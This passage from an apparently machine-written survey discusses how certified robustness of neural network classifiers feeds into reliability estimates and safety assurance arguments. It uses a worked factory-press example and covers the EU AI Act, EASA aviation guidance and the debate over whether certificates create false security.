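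Zargarbashi and colleagues use the term "inverse ball" for the set of original inputs that an attacker could have changed into the received input. For l2 changes it is identical to the ordinary ball, since distance is the same in both directions. For text the two can differ. If an attacker can insert up to three words, the original is the received text with up to three words deleted, so the certificate has to cover deletions rather than insertions.

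### Weighting regions by how often they occur

Reliability engineers describe a system's use with an operational profile, which gives the probability that each possible input will be the next one. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses this profile to connect robustness proofs to the probability that the next input causes a failure.

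In one illustration, inputs are spread evenly along a line, with verified intervals around the known data points. If the intervals cover 99% of the line and every prediction in them is correct, the network fails on at most 1% of inputs. An assessor who doubts the verifier or the labels may have only, say, 90% confidence in this bound. Conservative Bayesian inference then updates this confidence with experience from operation, starting from the least favourable prior belief compatible with the 90%.

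For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and the requirement is at most 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 inputs without a failure, the least favourable prior gives 95.7% confidence that the system meets the requirement. After 5,000, it gives 99.9%. The calculation assumes that inputs are independent and that the network and operational profile do not change.

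Verified intervals can cover most of a line, but l2 balls cover practically none of the space of images. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore divide the input space into small cells and estimate an error rate for each. The probability of misclassifying the next input is

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of an error if it does. If 90% of inputs fall in cells with an error rate of 0.1% and 10% in cells with a rate of 5%, then λ is 0.59%.

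One minus certified accuracy is a crude version of this sum. It gives every test image the same weight and an error of 0 if the image is certified and correct, or 1 otherwise. The cell model allows values in between, which it estimates in four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each should contain only one true class.
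2. Estimate the profile by placing a smooth bump of probability on every data point and adding up the bumps.
3. Give each cell a label, classify random points inside it and count the errors. If the cell contains no data, use the network's own majority vote as the label.
4. Add up the weighted error rates and combine their uncertainties.

The first three rows below use data with only two numbers per input. The Siemens row comes from a public challenge on assessing AI dependability.

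| Data | Test error | Cell errors, equal weights | Cell errors, weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

On the Siemens data, weighting raises the estimate because many inputs fall near the decision boundary, where errors are most common. But all three estimates for two-dimensional data are below the test error, and the one for sparse data is almost ten times lower. If the test set represents the profile, as the model assumes of its data, test error and λ estimate the same probability and should roughly agree. The labels for empty cells are a likely cause of the difference. If the network is consistently wrong in an empty cell, its vote gives the cell the wrong label, and the cell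 appears free of errors.

The confidence limits also need caution. The published 97.5% upper limit for the Siemens data is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but the formula given for it would produce about 0.88% unless the column labelled as variances actually contains standard deviations.

For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed MNIST images to 8 numbers and CIFAR-10 images to 16, and tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported time per cell, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. The error rates for images are high because the networks are fragile, but blurring from the compression may also contribute.

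In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) replaced the most probable cells with a weighted random sample. They applied the method to object detectors for a simulated underwater vehicle and for a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Adversarial training improved the estimated reliability of the underwater vehicle's detector. It lowered the average precision (a measure of detection accuracy) of the ground vehicle's detector from 0.98 to about 0.81. The results suggest that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

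Both versions of the model estimate λᵢ from random points, so a rare adversarial example inside a cell hardly affects the result. A certificate would be stronger evidence, because if a cell lies entirely inside the certified ball of a correctly classified input and the true label is constant across the cell, the cell's error rate is zero for any distribution of inputs. But the MNIST regions that Dong and colleagues tested allow each pixel to change by 0.3, and covering one takes an l2 radius of 8.4, which is far larger than the usual certified radius.

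### When the profile is uncertain

Recent work applies the same approach to language models, using broad task categories instead of tiny cells. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers 87.3% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them 58.8% of the time. Usage records may not be enough to determine a user's mix, because important kinds of task can be rare in them and user feedback can be selective.

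*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about the mix of inputs in operation by calculating with a range of profiles instead of one. The same method would work for certified accuracy. Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 70% by day and 40% at night, and 2 of 10 logged inputs came at night. With a prior worth two observations, the share of night inputs could be from 2/12 to 4/12, so overall certified accuracy is between 60% and 65%. With 20 night inputs out of 100, the range narrows to between 63.5% and 64.1%.

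### Robustness over a whole distribution or region

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose a measure called tower robustness, which averages over both random inputs and random perturbations. It is named after the tower law of probability, by which the average of the per-input averages equals the overall average. An evaluator can therefore draw each input and perturbation together and apply an exact statistical test to the number of errors. The result applies to the population of inputs under random noise. It does not guarantee robustness to an attacker, because a network can withstand random noise and still fail under much smaller adversarial changes.

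Verification can bound the probability of a safe output without sampling error. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a known input distribution and search for regions where the output is provably safe or provably unsafe, refining the regions according to their probability. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe regions is an upper bound. Both bounds depend on how accurately the distribution supplied by the user describes the inputs in operation.

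Deterministic global robustness requires no assumption about the distribution of inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) verifies that whenever two inputs in a box-shaped region are within a chosen distance of each other, their outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount. Such a proof covers new inputs in that region, but a classifier still has to abstain near its decision boundary.

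## What can a certificate support in an assurance argument?

A certificate can support one step of an assurance argument, a structured case that a system is safe or secure enough for a particular use. Its writers start with an overall claim, such as "this machine is acceptably safe to operate in this factory", and divide it into smaller claims until evidence such as a test report or a proof supports each one. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) explains that the argument is meant to show another party, such as a regulator, that the evidence warrants the overall claim.

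Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Claims, evidence, assumptions and the context of use have separate boxes, so a reader can see which assumptions each claim depends on. AMLAS, guidance that Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021, applies the notation to machine learning. Developers who follow it turn a safety requirement for the whole system into performance and robustness requirements for the network, then collect evidence at each stage from data collection to deployment.

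A defeater is a reason why an argument might fail. For a certificate, it could be an adversarial example inside the certified ball, which would refute the claim, or a bug in the certifier, which would leave the claim without support. The certificate could also be valid but irrelevant, for example if it covers only small l2 changes and the attacker can rotate the image. Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, which they proposed in 2020. They also recommend making each step deductive where possible, by stating every premise the conclusion needs. Any remaining doubt then concerns a premise, which someone can try to support or refute.

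### The exact claim

A deterministic l2 certificate proves that one network F gives the same prediction for one input x and every input x′ within l2 distance ε of it. F is a specific set of weights run in a specific kind of arithmetic. For example, the specification that Tobler and colleagues wrote for their certifier defines the network in exact arithmetic and the prediction as the class with the highest score, with ties going to the class listed first. The altered input x′ can be any list of real numbers of the right length, including lists that no camera could produce. For randomized smoothing, F is the smoothed classifier, and the statement also needs a failure probability.

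The radius ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the input. Many programs standardise pixel values before passing them to the network, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. For CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is about 0.25, so a radius of 0.5 on the standardised values is about 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

The certified statement does not refer to an attacker, the true label or an accident. Zhao and colleagues conclude that evidence of local robustness cannot by itself justify a safety claim about a whole system. The rest of the assurance argument has to supply the premises that connect the certificate to that claim.

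### A worked argument

Suppose a factory press must not start while someone is inside its enclosure. When an operator pushes the start button, a camera takes a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, and a Lipschitz network classifies the enclosure as "clear" or "occupied". If the controller cannot certify the answer at radius ε, it treats the enclosure as occupied. A laser scanner checks the floor separately, and the press starts only if both checks show that the enclosure is clear. An attacker outside the building tries to make the press start while someone is inside the enclosure by using a radio transmitter to disturb the signal in the camera's analogue cable. The figures below are invented for illustration.

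| Claim | Extra premise | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change of length ε or less alters the answer for the received picture | The certifier is sound, and the controller runs the certified network | A checked proof and program, with an allowance for rounding | A bug, or a conversion of the network after certification |
| The attack did not change the answer | The attacker cannot move the picture by more than ε | Measurements of interference, locked doors | A stronger transmitter, or access to the controller |
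| The camera misses at most 1 in 1,000 people | Test pictures resemble future ones | 3,000 labelled pictures without a miss | New work clothes or lighting |
| The press starts on a person at most once in 100,000 years | Ten dangerous starts are attempted each year, and the scanner independently misses 1 person in 1,000 | Factory logs, tests of the scanner | Steam that affects both devices |
| The risk is acceptable | Once in 10,000 years is a suitable limit | Regulations, records of existing presses | A regulator or the workers reject the limit |

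The first two claims and the limit on the attacker together imply, by the theorem of Mangal and colleagues, that the network gives the same answer for the received picture as for the untampered one. This argument is deductive, so the doubt is in its premises. Proofs and tests can support the soundness of the certifier, but the limit on the attacker is a claim about the physical world.

### Choosing ε from the attacker's limits

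The l2 norm suits this attack because the sum of the squared interference voltages over one picture is proportional to the energy of the interference. Suppose engineers place the strongest transmitter they consider plausible at the fence and measure at most 2 millivolts of interference (root mean square) on a cable with a range of 1 volt. The attacker can then change the picture's 3,072 values by an l2 distance of at most 0.002 × √3,072, or about 0.111.

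The camera converts the voltages to whole numbers from 0 to 4,095. Rounding can move each value by half a step in the untampered picture and half a step the other way in the altered one. This adds at most √3,072/4,095, or 0.014, to the l2 distance between the pictures, so the total is about 0.124. A certificate at radius 36/255, or 0.141, covers this, but would not if the interference exceeded 2.3 millivolts. With only 256 levels per value, rounding alone could add 0.217, which is more than the certified radius.

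Processing between the cable and the network can amplify the interference, so the engineers would have to measure or bound it after that processing. For example, the standard sRGB brightness curve multiplies small changes in the darkest parts of a picture by about 13.

The radius ε must be small enough that the ball contains no pictures with a different true label. Dong and colleagues derive an upper limit on ε from the distances between data points with different labels. Here, erasing a person who fills 5% of the picture and differs from the background by 0.3 of the brightness range would take an l2 change of about 3.7, so a change of 0.141 cannot do it.

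The measurement supports the figure of 2 millivolts, but the choice of transmitter is a judgement about what an attacker would bring. A security team could defend that choice by citing a survey of available equipment and the distance to the fence. If the engineers had chosen 36/255 only because research papers report it, this step of the argument would have no support.

### From a correct answer to a hazard rate

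The claim about accuracy is statistical. If the camera missed 0.1% of people, the chance of no misses in 3,000 independent pictures would be about 5%. The test therefore supports a miss rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, if future pictures resemble the test pictures. An attack within ε cannot push the miss rate above that limit, because every certified "clear" is also the network's answer for the untampered picture.

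Without an attack, the certifier might also block some of the network's own mistakes. The assurance argument can't depend on this, because an attacker could move a misclassified image further from the decision boundary so that the wrong answer passes the certifier's check.

With ten dangerous starts attempted each year, the expected number of accidents is 10 × 0.001 × 0.001 per year, or one in 100,000 years. The multiplication is deductive, but it assumes that the two devices fail independently. If steam caused the scanner to miss 1 in 50 of the people the camera misses, the rate would rise to one in 5,000 years, twice the limit. Zhao and colleagues describe how to divide a reliability target between two such devices as an open problem, because a difficult situation can cause both to fail. Independence is even less certain under a deliberate attack, because the same transmitter might also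 disturb the scanner, which has no certificate.

If the network used randomized smoothing, each certificate could have a 0.1% chance of being false. Adding this to the miss rate gives one accident in 50,000 years. If operators pressed the button ten times for the same picture, that chance could rise to 1% and the accident rate to about one in 9,000 years, which exceeds the limit.

Keeping the press stopped when a certificate fails is safe, but it creates another risk, because staff may bypass a check that often stops the press when the enclosure is empty. The Fashion MNIST network that Murray tested had no certificate for 18% of its test images under the worst-case allowance for rounding. If the check blocked that share of starts with an empty enclosure, someone would probably disconnect the camera.

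The last step, deciding whether a rate is an acceptable risk, requires a value judgement. Dong and colleagues suggest systematic methods for identifying hazards and tracing how component failures combine. They would justify the risk limit by comparison with human performance or with systems that don't use machine learning. This comparison can make the limit easier to defend, but it can't prove that the workers should accept it.

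### When the certificate carries weight

Without a certificate, a cautious assessor would have to allow for an attack that always makes the camera report "clear". If the attacker interfered with every dangerous start, only the scanner would remain as a safeguard, and the expected rate would be one accident in 100 years. The certificate and the limit on interference reduce this to one in 100,000 years. Few other kinds of evidence could justify such a reduction, because attack tests cover only the attacks that someone has tried.

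The benefit of certification depends on how often attacks happen, since certified networks are usually less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose an uncertified network missed only 1 in 5,000 people in normal operation but everyone under attack. The certified network, with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, would be safer only if an attack accompanied more than about 1 in 1,250 dangerous starts. A factory with no plausible attacker would be safer with the uncertified network.

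A certificate adds almost nothing to an argument about a website's filter for banned pictures. The person who uploads a picture controls every pixel and can crop it, draw over it or choose a different picture. No value of ε limits this attacker, so the certificate does not support the claim that banned pictures rarely get through. It would still show that tiny accidental changes, such as rounding, do not affect the filter's output. The rest of the argument would depend on testing, monitoring and people who review doubtful uploads.

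### What standards and law ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Formal methods prove properties mathematically, as certifiers do. The standard covers how to select, apply and manage these methods. Its scope statement sets no minimum radius or certified accuracy, so a developer who follows the standard still has to justify both.

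The main legal requirement in the European Union is in the AI Act. Its *Article 15*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples.

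Article 15 does not mention certificates, norms or radii. A certificate could be evidence of a measure against adversarial examples, but it would cover only a small part of what the article requires. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that robustness research also covers natural changes, such as a shift in the kind of data a system receives. A separate paragraph of Article 15 deals with errors and faults, and suggests backup systems and other forms of redundancy. The laser scanner would be more relevant to that paragraph than the camera's certificate.

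These requirements do not apply yet. Under an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

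The press would fall under separate rules, because the same amendment moved machinery to a group of products to which Article 15 does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect those of the AI Act, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems that follow harmonised standards will be legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only harmonised standard for high-risk systems published so far covers quality management. A developer therefore cannot yet use a harmonised standard to show that a given certified accuracy satisfies Article 15.

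Aviation guidance is more specific about how to choose a perturbation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a concept paper for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Applicants must define measures of stability and robustness and set acceptable levels for them. In stability tests, the size of the perturbation should represent the conditions in which the system will operate, which is the same principle as deriving ε from measured interference.

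EASA treats stability and robustness as separate objectives. Stability concerns expected fluctuations such as sensor noise, and applicants must verify it across all intended operating conditions, including rare cases. Robustness concerns adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the intended conditions, and adversarial test cases. EASA calls formal methods a promising way to meet the robustness objective, but observes that they seem limited for now to local evaluations, a category that includes l2 certificates.

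The concept paper also covers differences between the network that developers verify and the one that runs on the aircraft. Applicants must check the effect of any conversion or optimisation and define how far the outputs of the two versions may differ. If they move an existing network to a new processor, they must repeat the implementation checks, but EASA expects no change to the stability and robustness evidence. That expectation may be wrong for a certificate whose allowance for rounding depends on the processor, so the implementation checks would have to cover that allowance.

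In the ForMuLA project, reported in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial network. The network estimated the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. EASA reports that formal and statistical methods together provided evidence about the data and about the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The partners also found that the tools need further development to handle larger networks. The project was a demonstration, not an approval of a system for flight.

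Ducoffe (2024) presents a similar local check for surrogate models, which are fast networks that imitate a slower simulation. The check requires the network's output to stay between a lower and an upper limit for every input in a small region around a given point. Because the network predicts numbers instead of classes, the acceptable error depends on the engineering task. A proof that the output stays within 5% is useful only if the rest of the design can tolerate a 5% error.

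Binding aviation rules are still being prepared. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation.

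### The dispute over false security

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". They are partly concerned that words such as "guaranteed" and "certified defence" suggest protection against every attack, so a company may decide that it needs no other security measures. Attackers can then use a method the certificate doesn't cover, such as rotating the image. Cullen and colleagues compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that companies can advertise while giving users little real protection.

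They also accept the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think overconfidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. They answer the objection that certificates are currently meant for technical users by saying that managers and customers will eventually rely on them too.

In the press example, if the factory removed the laser scanner because the camera is "certified", the expected rate would rise from one accident in 100,000 years to one in 100 years, even though every certificate could still be true. The error would be to treat a proof about small changes as a proof that the camera detects people.

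Cullen and colleagues don't measure how often companies make this mistake, and they call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. Their argument is a good reason to describe certificates carefully, but it doesn't show that a system with certificates is usually less secure than the same system without them.

The main argument for narrow proofs is that new attacks have broken most of the defences that had passed earlier tests. A valid certificate would have ruled out any successful attack within its radius. Mangal and colleagues also argue that certificates protect against attackers whose perturbations cannot exceed ε.

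Attack tests are still useful when a network has a certificate. They can expose a faulty certifier, as they did with GloRo's code. They also cover rotations, stickers and other changes outside the certified l2 ball. An assessor with both can use the certificate to support the claim about small changes and the tests for everything else.

Dong and colleagues raise a different objection, that a yes-or-no proof about the worst case is neither necessary nor realistic because every practical application accepts some risk. They prefer to estimate the proportion of nearby inputs that the network gets wrong. Such an estimate works well for random disturbances, but an attacker can search for a rare failure that noise would almost never produce, so a claim about attacks still needs a bound on the worst case.

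For a claim about an attacker limited to perturbations of at most ε, a valid certificate is stronger evidence than a failed attack on the same network. Whether that claim matters depends on the rest of the argument. The worry that certificates create false security is most justified when a company reports the certificate without the premises.

### What to disclose

A single percentage can be misleading. A report could describe Murray's CIFAR-10 network as anything from 17% to 46% certified at the same radius and on the same images, depending on whether the figure includes wrong predictions and how it allows for rounding.

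| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact network, its preprocessing and its number format | The certificate may not hold after retraining or conversion |
| The norm, the radius and the scale of the input | The same radius can mean different changes to the original image |
| The reason for choosing ε, and known attacks outside the ball | A reader can judge whether the limit on the attacker is plausible |
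| The certifier, its version and how someone checked it | A bug can produce false certificates |
| For smoothing: the noise level, the number of votes, the failure probability and the rule on repeated runs | Repeated runs increase the chance of a false certificate |
| The number and source of the test inputs, and how many networks the developer trained | Small samples and selection of the best network can inflate the result |
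| Clean accuracy, certified accuracy, accuracy under attack and the share of certified predictions that are wrong | Each figure answers a different question |
| What the system does when certification fails, and how often this happens | The fallback may be unsafe, or staff may bypass the check |

Cullen and colleagues also want reports to include the computing time, the memory requirements and how far the work can run in parallel. Smoothing needs many runs, but a company can spread them over several processors. Other methods may need more memory than the company has. They also want reports to put the radius in context, because all the other images in a dataset may lie within a distance of 2 from a given image, while in another dataset none may. A report could include the typical distance from an image to the nearest image of another class, and examples of the largest permitted change.

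Certificates also need a date and a plan for renewal. Cullen and colleagues point out that established frameworks for information security and AI risk treat assessment as continuous. In the press example, the factory would have to check the network again after installing new software, and measure the interference again if a new transmitter appeared near the fence. The original proof would still be mathematically correct after either change, but the factory could be relying on a premise that no longer holds.

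Disclosure conflicts to some extent with the advice to restrict access to certificates, which can help attackers. A developer can publish the method's limits and its results for the whole test set, but give the radii of live inputs only to operators and assessors who need them. Publishing the certifier's code would let outsiders look for errors without access to those radii.
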